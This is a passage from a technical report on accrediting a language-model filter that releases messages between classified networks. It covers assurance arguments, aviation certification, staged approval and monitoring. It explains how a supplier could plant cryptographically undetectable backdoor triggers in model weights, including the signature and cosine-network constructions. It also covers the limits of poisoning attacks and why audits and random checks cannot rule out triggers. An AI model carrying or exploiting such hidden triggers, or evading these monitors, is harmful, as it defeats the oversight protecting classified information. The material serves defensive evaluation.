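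| Taylor and colleagues | One team of three or four people | Separate two underperforming models from three harmless ones | One of five right, then two of five |

### Planted triggers

The version controls required at class A1 stop outsiders from tampering with trusted code, but they don't protect against hostile developers. A hostile supplier of weights could plant a backdoor that makes the filter release any message containing a secret pattern and behave normally otherwise.

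*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for some triggers, no efficient program can tell a model with the trigger from a clean one. It gives two main constructions.

The first uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The supplier adds a check to the model that overrides its normal answer whenever one part of the input is a valid signature of the rest. A tester without the key can't feasibly find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ. The proof assumes only that there are *one-way functions*, which are easy to calculate but hard to reverse, and most cryptography requires the same assumption. The method works for any classifier, but somebody who reads the weights may notice the check.

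The second construction is hidden even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple network with one hidden layer, which classifies an input **x** by the sign of

Σ *wᵢ* cos(2π(**g***ᵢ*·**x** + *bᵢ*)).

An honest developer draws the numbers in each **g***ᵢ* at random and then trains the weights *wᵢ*. The attacker instead draws those numbers from a distribution that looks random but contains a secret direction. Adding the secret key to **x** shifts the inside of every cosine by about half a turn. Since cos(*θ* + π) = −cos *θ*, every term changes sign, and so does the answer. Telling the two distributions apart would require solving problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are intractable. But anyone who sees both an original input and its altered version can obtain the key by subtracting one from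 the other.

Unless the cryptographic assumptions are false, the two results rule out a general method for certifying that a network is free of triggers. Goldwasser and colleagues proved the second result for networks with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights stay random, and left open whether it extends to networks trained in the usual way. Neither result shows that commercial language models contain such triggers, or that every trigger is undetectable.

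The first result also limits what testing can show about the example filter, however the filter is designed. Random tests would miss a trigger with rare enough wording, even if it used no cryptography.

Some precautions don't require finding the trigger. The guard converts messages to a standard form, which removes any trigger that depends on capitals, spacing or listed synonyms, but not one that uses other wording. The organisation can also repeat a training run to check a supplier's work, but it must generate the random starting weights itself. If it uses the supplier's, it will reproduce the trigger and the hashes will still match. Further training may not remove the trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to build a network that ordinary training leaves unchanged.

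Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that an attacker who can only mislabel training examples cannot install a trigger rule that is cryptographically hard to reconstruct. The model can pick up the rule only if the training process can learn it from labelled examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same process and learn it too.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion weights, using rules about sequences of 16 numbers. When the rule depended on one secret position, the attacked models followed it with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's models learned it with 85–93% accuracy. When the rule mixed all 16 positions using secret multipliers, neither set of models did better than chance.

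The result helps the organisation against an insider who mislabels messages in its archive, but only after someone has collected enough examples of the trigger to reconstruct its rule. It doesn't address how to discover that a trigger exists, and it doesn't cover a supplier who edits the weights directly or chooses the random numbers used in training.

### Using interpretability on the filter

The complete account that B3 requires is unlikely to arrive soon. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems. Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. That team used to concentrate on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, but now gives priority to catching misbehaviour that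 a model's written reasoning does not reveal and to finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. The organisation shouldn't plan an evaluation that depends on a complete account, although neither team's decision shows that one is impossible.

Interpretability can already help analysts find when the filter bases its decisions on the wrong cues. They can list the features that most affect its scores on 1,000 withheld messages and pick out any unrelated to the policy. For each of these features, the developers write messages with and without the corresponding cue, as they did for the routing line, and count the filter's decisions. The evaluator can accept the result without trusting the interpretability tool used to choose the test.

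Interpretability can also help the red team decide where to test first. If a probe for ship positions works well on messages about fuel but poorly on messages about crew leave, the testers should start with crew leave. The organisation could also run a probe on live traffic as an extra check that can only withhold messages. As with a withhold-only model, a bad probe would stop harmless messages but would not add wrongful releases.

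Interpretability cannot certify that a trigger or a wrong basis is absent. Suppose one supplied model in 100 contains a planted trigger, and an audit wrongly flags 20% of clean models. The value of the audit then depends on how often it flags models that do have a trigger:

| Share of triggered models that the audit flags | Chance of a trigger after a clean audit | Chance of a trigger after a flag |
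|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.3% | 3.6% |
| 22% | 0.98% | 1.1% |
| 20% | 1% | 1% |

The first row uses the success rate of the teams in the 2025 audit, and the second uses the average for the hardest models in *AuditBench*. Both rates are generous, because those auditors knew there was something to find. A flag is a reason to investigate, and auditors can confirm it by producing a message that sets off the trigger. The last row applies to a trigger that is undetectable in Goldwasser and colleagues' sense. The audit would flag models with the trigger as often as clean ones, so its result is no evidence of whether a model has the trigger.

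## Combining the evidence and granting a limited approval

An accrediting official must base one decision on several kinds of evidence: a proof about the guard's conventional code, a measured miss rate, a red-team report and an audit that found no trigger. No formula combines these, so engineers in safety-critical industries instead use an assurance argument, a structured case that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it and the known reasons to doubt it.

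### An argument for the example filter

The top claim has to be something the official can act on, such as "used on this network within the stated limits, the filter will cause fewer than one wrongful release a year". The developers divide it into smaller claims that together support it. For each smaller claim, they list the evidence and the doubts that would defeat it.

| Sub-claim | Main evidence | Doubts that would defeat it |
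|---|---|---|
| 1. No message leaves unless the filter answers "release" | Proof of the guard's conventional code; penetration tests | The proof exempts an administrator's bypass; a driver outside the proof is faulty |
| 2. The guard is running the evaluated configuration | Hash checks at every start; test messages replayed each morning | Somebody altered the reference hashes along with the files |
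| 3. On ordinary traffic, the miss rate is below 1 in 14,600 | A test on 43,700 secrets without a miss | The traffic has changed; labels are wrong; the model saw the test messages in training |
| 4. A dishonest sender cannot get a secret out | Two red teams without a success; a limit on retries | Several senders work together; somebody invents a better attack |
| 5. The organisation will notice a failing filter and stop it | Checks on released messages; a tested way to switch the filter off | The checkers overlook the same secrets as the filter |
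| Assumption: the weights contain no planted trigger | Audits and text standardisation, which are partial evidence at best | A trigger that no audit can detect |

The last row is an assumption because the developers can't support it. The official has to accept or reject it knowingly.

The developers use the doubts in the third column to decide what to investigate. If the column is empty, probably nobody has looked for doubts. If the doubt is that labels are wrong, a new panel can relabel 500 messages. The developers then record whether the result removed the doubt, reduced it or left it for the official to accept.

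The top claim requires all five sub-claims to hold. If the official is 95% sure of each, and they are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.95⁵, or 77%. If they are not independent, it could be as low as 1 − 5 × 0.05, or 75%. To be 95% sure of the top claim, the official needs to be about 99% sure of each sub-claim. Confidence in the top claim also can't exceed confidence in the weakest sub-claim. If the official is only 80% sure that the filter resists dishonest senders, another year of proof work on the guard's code can't raise confidence in the top claim above 80%.

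### When two results share a weakness

Two good results for the same sub-claim seem to make it much safer to accept. Suppose the official initially thinks the filter is equally likely to be good or bad. A good filter always passes a certain test, and a bad one passes 5% of the time. After one pass, the chance that the filter is bad falls from 50% to 4.8%. After a second, independent pass, it falls to 0.25%.

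Now suppose both tests use messages from the same archive, and there is a 4% chance that the model saw that archive in training. If it did, even a bad filter passes everything. A bad filter then passes both tests with probability

0.04 + 0.96 × 0.05² ≈ 0.042.

| Evidence | Chance that the filter is bad |
|---|---|
| One test from the archive | 8.1% |
| Two tests from the same archive | 4.1% |
| Any number of tests from the same archive | Never below 3.8% |
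| Two tests from separate archives, each with its own 4% risk | 0.8% |

Developers who run a third test on the old archive are therefore wasting most of their effort. They would learn more from a smaller test on messages written after training ended.

Shared reviewers are harder to spot than a shared archive. The same few people may label the test messages, judge whether the red team succeeded, and check released messages in service. If they misread one paragraph of the classification guide, all three results will agree but be wrong. The developers can list the data, people, guide and software behind each piece of evidence and look for anything that appears in every list.

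### Learning assurance in aviation

Aviation regulators have already had to decide what to accept when nobody can trace a program's behaviour to its code. For conventional aircraft software, a developer links every requirement to the lines of code that meet it, then shows that the tests have exercised all the code. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) explains why both steps fail for a neural network. People can't interpret the weights, so they can't link them to requirements. Every input also exercises every neuron to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage while showing almost nothing about whether the network works correctly.

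The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) responded with "learning assurance". Its 2024 guidance defines this as planned, systematic work to show with adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The trained model must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance and keep doing so on new data and under foreseeable disturbances.

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V that goes down from requirements to code and back up through testing. Learning assurance makes it a W by adding a second V for data, training and evaluation of the trained model. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes a version whose last step is an independent check that the developers used the data correctly throughout. Most of the demands in this process have a counterpart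 for the example filter.

| Subject | What EASA expects | How far the example filter can meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | A precise description of the inputs for which the model is designed | Conventional code can enforce length and format, but can't recognise an unfamiliar subject |
| Data | Complete, representative and correctly labelled | Achievable in part; the archive lacks the secrets that earlier reviewers missed |
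| Training | Records that trace each version of the model to its data and training run | Achievable for the organisation's own training, but not for the supplier's |
| Generalisation | A measured limit on how much worse the model does on new data | Sampling gives a limit for ordinary traffic |
| Robustness | Acceptable performance in adverse conditions | Red-teaming gives evidence only against attackers of a stated grade |
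| Installation | Proof that the model behaves the same on the aircraft's hardware as in development | Achievable by replaying messages and comparing scores |

The largest difference between the two fields is that a release filter faces an opponent who searches for its weak points. A network that looks for other aircraft has to cope with natural conditions such as cloud and glare. Aviation also requires a security assessment, but a good result on representative data is stronger evidence there than it is for a release filter.

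EASA accepts that developers may be unable to open the "AI black box" fully, so it limits what a network may do. Aircraft components are graded from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to D, where the effect would be minor. EASA will initially accept networks trained on labelled examples only at C or below, and networks trained on unlabelled data only at D. Developers can't use the components surrounding a network to justify giving it a lower grade.

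EASA also sorts applications by how much authority they have. At Level 1, the system assists a person, who makes the decision. At Level 2, it may act automatically while a person oversees it and can override it. At Level 3, it has full authority, and a person monitors it remotely or not at all. By analogy, the adviser role belongs at Level 1 and the withhold-only role roughly at Level 2. A filter that releases secrets-bearing traffic on its own belongs at Level 3. It would also need a high grade, because a serious wrongful release can't be undone. EASA's 2024 guidance doesn't allow that combination.

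### The American approach and the rules in 2026

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started with individual applications instead of general guidance. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe one from Collins Aerospace, a small network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. The network is graded D, and the FAA and Collins agreed on what evidence would show compliance. Its developers can check its answers independently against the conventional algorithm it replaces, which needs much more computation. The filter's developers have no such algorithm and must rely on reviewers, who disagree with each other.

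The two regulators also differ on what to examine. European and American standards bodies are jointly writing a standard for machine learning in aviation, ED-324. The FAA is concerned that the draft concentrates on the development process and says too little about the finished model. The FAA wants measurements of the model, including its expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input and how completely the data cover the valid inputs. This approach suits the example filter better, because the supplier may not share its training records. But good records might make a hidden trigger harder to plant.

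None of this is settled law. EASA published its first proposed rules in November 2025. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, they cover Levels 1 and 2 and leave generative AI for later. A filter built on a large language model would therefore probably fall outside them. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the proposed rules also exclude safety-related systems that keep learning in service. The comment period closed in March 2026, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that EASA had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular parts of aviation.

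In June, EASA (2026) also released a draft of its next guidance, which explores Level 3 for the first time. ED-324 was due in mid-2026, and in June EUROCAE (2026), the European body helping to write it, still listed it as under development. It covers only grades C and D because its drafters could not agree on guidance for A and B.

Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, criticises EASA for setting objectives without regulatory guidance on the tools and methods for meeting them. The filter's developers would face the same problem. They can use aviation's list of questions, but aviation has no agreed standard for judging whether the answers are good enough.

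### Who approves devices between US classified networks

US agencies call a guard a "cross-domain solution". The National Security Agency's (NSA's) *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office* describes the office that oversees these devices across the government, sets their security requirements and supervises their testing. The requirements, known as Raise the Bar, apply to every such device that protects US classified information and to those sold for export. The NSA keeps the full documents on Intelink, a restricted government network.

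Adam (2024), in *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)*, sets out the Defense Department's approval process in four phases:

1. The agency confirms that it needs to connect the networks, and decides whether to buy a device, modify one or build one.
2. Engineers design and document the solution, and a laboratory tests its security if necessary.
3. Engineers install the device, test it on site and assess the actual risk.
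4. Inspectors visit, the agency installs patches, and officials renew the accreditation every year.

A device must be on the office's approved list, called the baseline, before an agency can deploy it. The authorising official (formerly the accrediting official) must still approve its use, and a connection may need approval from the officials of several networks.

The laboratory assessment takes months and includes penetration testing, according to Owl Cyber Defense's vendor announcement, *NCDSMO Certified XD Vision*. A full assessment tests every feature, even those the customer doesn't plan to use. That is reasonable for a device with a list of features, but nobody can list everything a general-purpose language model can do. A smaller "delta" assessment tests whatever has changed since the last one. Retraining can change any of a model's decisions, so its delta assessment would have to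 be nearly a full one.

Adam estimates that a new device takes at least two to five years to build and costs millions of dollars, and recommends buying or modifying an existing one where possible. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *X-ARBITOR* describes its design as one of a limited number of patterns that Raise the Bar accepts. The filter's developers would therefore do better to add a withhold-only model to a listed guard than to propose a new kind of guard, though they would still need a laboratory to test the modification.

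As far as public sources show, nobody has approved a neural model to release information between classified networks on its own. NSA's public description of its programme doesn't mention machine learning. Neither does *DISA Citadel receives cross-domain solution authorization, extends software transfer capability to customers* (Mohseni, 2025), which announces approval of a device that links unclassified and classified software development. Much of this work is secret, so an approval could exist without outsiders knowing. The demand for faster transfers is public, however. *Everfox launches new high-speed guard* (Intelligence Community News) reports that the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy calls for quicker access to data across classification levels.

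### What the State Department's pilot measured

The closest public precedent is declassification, in which officials decide whether old secrets can become public. The State Department turned to machine learning because it had too many diplomatic cables for people to review, according to the Public Interest Declassification Board's *Public Meeting Highlights Artificial Intelligence (AI) Applications for Modernizing Declassification* (2024). Data scientists trained a classifier on reviewers' decisions about cables from 1995 and 1996. It sorts new cables into three groups: declassify, keep secret and unsure. People review the unsure cables and a random sample of the other two groups.

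Government Executive (2023) reported that the classifier agreed with human reviewers on about 96% of more than 78,000 cables from 1997, and reduced the manual work by up to 63%. For the 1998 cables, the department gave more detailed results in slides that the National Academies, a US scientific advisory body, have published. People needed to review only 20% of the cables. After a first check and retraining, a second check produced these results:

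| Classifier's decision | Cables checked | Expected agreement | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declassify | 2,037 | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| Keep secret | 405 | 85.0% | 58.1% |

The department traced the apparently serious classifier failure in the second row to reviewers who had misinterpreted the declassification guidance. Retraining the classifier to match those reviewers would have taught it their mistake.

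The first row is the relevant one for a release filter. Reviewers disagreed with about ten of the 2,037 decisions to declassify, or one in 200. If one in 200 of the example filter's releases were wrongful, that would be nearly ten messages a day. The filter would then release a quarter of the 40 messages a day that must not be released, even though about 99.5% of its releases would be correct. The department's figure is good for its purpose, but a guard would need a far lower error rate.

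The cables were also an easier case. They were about 25 years old, and nobody writing them in 1998 was trying to deceive a classifier. The department could process a whole year's cables, check a sample and retrain before publishing anything, whereas a guard has to decide within seconds whether to release something as current as a plan for next week.

By June 2024, the classifier had reviewed 450,000 cables, according to the U.S. Department of State's *State AI Pilot Results* (2024). The department kept people involved to label training data, check quality, review uncertain cables and notice when the cables' subjects changed.

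### Approval in stages

The State Department gradually expanded its use of the classifier, in what the American Historical Association calls a "crawl-walk-run strategy". An official could approve the example filter in stages too, with each one producing evidence for the next. The figures here are illustrative.

| Stage | What the filter may do | Needed before it starts | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
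| 1. Shadow | Record a decision on every message, with no effect | Evidence for sub-claims 1 and 2 | Reviewers can't see its decisions |
| 2. Withhold only | Stop messages that the reviewers would release | 90 days in shadow, with at most one in 50 harmless messages withheld | The word list and the reviewers' work stay the same |
| 3. Low-risk release | Release supply requests from the stores office to one ally, without a reviewer | The whole assurance argument, restated for this traffic | 200 messages a day; ten per sender, of up to 200 words each; a reviewer takes over after three refusals in a week; people check 20% of releases |
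| 4. Wider release | Release other categories, added one at a time | Separate tests, red-teaming and a shadow period for each category | Set for each category; the most sensitive subjects always go to a reviewer |

The shadow stage also tests the human reviewers. When they release a message that the filter would have withheld, a panel can read it and decide which decision was right. The organisation can then compare the reviewers' miss rate with the filter's, at least for the secrets that the filter notices.

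Ninety days in shadow include about 3,600 messages that must stay. Suppose the filter misses none of them. If a category contains *N* secrets a year, and the filter has a clean record over *t* years, the 95% limit on its miss rate is about 3/(*Nt*). The limit on wrongful releases is therefore

*N* × 3/(*Nt*) = 3/*t* a year,

whatever the size of the category. For 90 days, that is about 12 a year. An official who wants a lower figure has to wait longer or rely on tests from the archive.

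The choice of category also limits wrongful releases, because the filter can't release more secrets than the category contains. If supply requests from the stores office include only six secrets a year, even a filter that released everything would cause only six wrongful releases a year. The first automated releases should therefore come from traffic that contains almost no secrets, even though this saves reviewers only their easiest work. The official is then relying mainly on how few secrets the category contains, with the filter as an extra precaution.

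Conventional code has to decide which messages belong to the category, using the sender, the destination and the format. If the model made that decision, it would control the limits on its own authority. An insider in the stores office could still put an operational secret into a supply request, but the cap of 2,000 words per sender per day limits the damage. With one release in five checked, a checker would have an 89% chance of reading at least one of ten stolen passages sent in a day, but only a 20% chance if the insider sent just one.

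### What monitoring can catch

In service, people can read a random share *f* of the released messages. If the filter makes *w* wrongful releases a day, and the checkers recognise every one they read, the chance of finding at least one within *d* days is

1 − (1 − *f*)^(*wd*).

Suppose the filter makes ten wrongful releases a day, about the rate implied by the State Department's figures. Checking a random 5% of all releases gives a 95% chance of finding at least one wrongful release within six days, since 1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.954, but 60 secrets will have been released by then. If the filter makes only one wrongful release in a year, checking a random 1% of releases gives a 1% chance of finding it.

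| Share checked | Messages read a day | Wrongful releases needed for a 95% chance of finding one | Time at ten a day | Time at one a week | Time at one a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19 | 299 | 30 days | Nearly 6 years | 299 years |
| 5% | 96 | 59 | 6 days | Just over a year | 59 years |
| 20% | 384 | 14 | 2 days | 14 weeks | 14 years |
| 50% | 960 | 5 | 1 day | 5 weeks | 5 years |

Random checks can therefore detect a broken filter but can't confirm that a filter is very good. Even if a year of 5% checks finds nothing, the filter could still have made 58 wrongful releases. Detection takes longer when the checkers miss secrets. If they overlooked 26% of them, as one of the two lawyers did in the experiment by Baron and colleagues, a 5% check would need eight days to catch the filter that makes ten wrongful releases a day.

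The organisation can get more from its checks by holding messages that aren't urgent until the checkers have read their sample, so that any secret they find never leaves. It can also count refusals. The filter normally stops about 79 messages a day, and a filter that misses ten more secrets a day would stop about 69. That drop is within ordinary variation for a single day, but over eight days the total shortfall would be more than three times the usual random variation. A quiet week could cause the same drop, so a low count is a reason to look more closely but doesn't prove that anything is wrong.

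The third way is to plant invented secrets in the traffic and have conventional code stop them after the filter has decided. If the filter is missing one secret in four, 20 planted messages have a 99.7% chance of revealing the problem the same day, and nobody has to read ordinary mail. People who know current operations must write new messages each time, because a fixed filter gives the same answers to old ones. The method won't reveal a weakness that the writers don't think of.

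### When to withdraw approval

The official should write the conditions for withdrawal into the approval, before anyone depends on the filter. Any of the following should return it to withhold-only, with reviewers reading everything:

- A checker finds one apparent wrongful release.
- A hash check or the morning replay fails.
- The number of refusals stays outside its normal range for a week.
- Somebody publishes an attack that works on the underlying model, and the red team has not yet tried it on the filter.
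- A new operation begins or the classification guide changes. (If the change affects only some subjects, conventional code may be able to send just those to reviewers.)
- The approval expires, which should happen at least once a year.

Finding a single wrongful release is reason enough to withdraw approval, because it probably isn't the only one. People who check 5% of releases find, on average, one in 20 of the wrongful ones. If the filter were causing one wrongful release a year, as the top claim allows, the chance of finding any in a year would be only 5%. A panel should still confirm that the release was wrongful, because the State Department's reviewers turned out to be mistaken in many of their disagreements with the classifier. It can do that while the filter is suspended.

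The official can realistically withdraw approval only if the organisation can work without the filter. If managers reassign the five reviewers once the filter releases most of the mail, switching it off would leave about 2,000 messages a day with nobody to read them, and the official would be under pressure to leave a doubtful filter running. The approval should therefore require the organisation to keep enough trained reviewers, and to prove it by switching the filter to withhold-only, without warning, for a day every few months.
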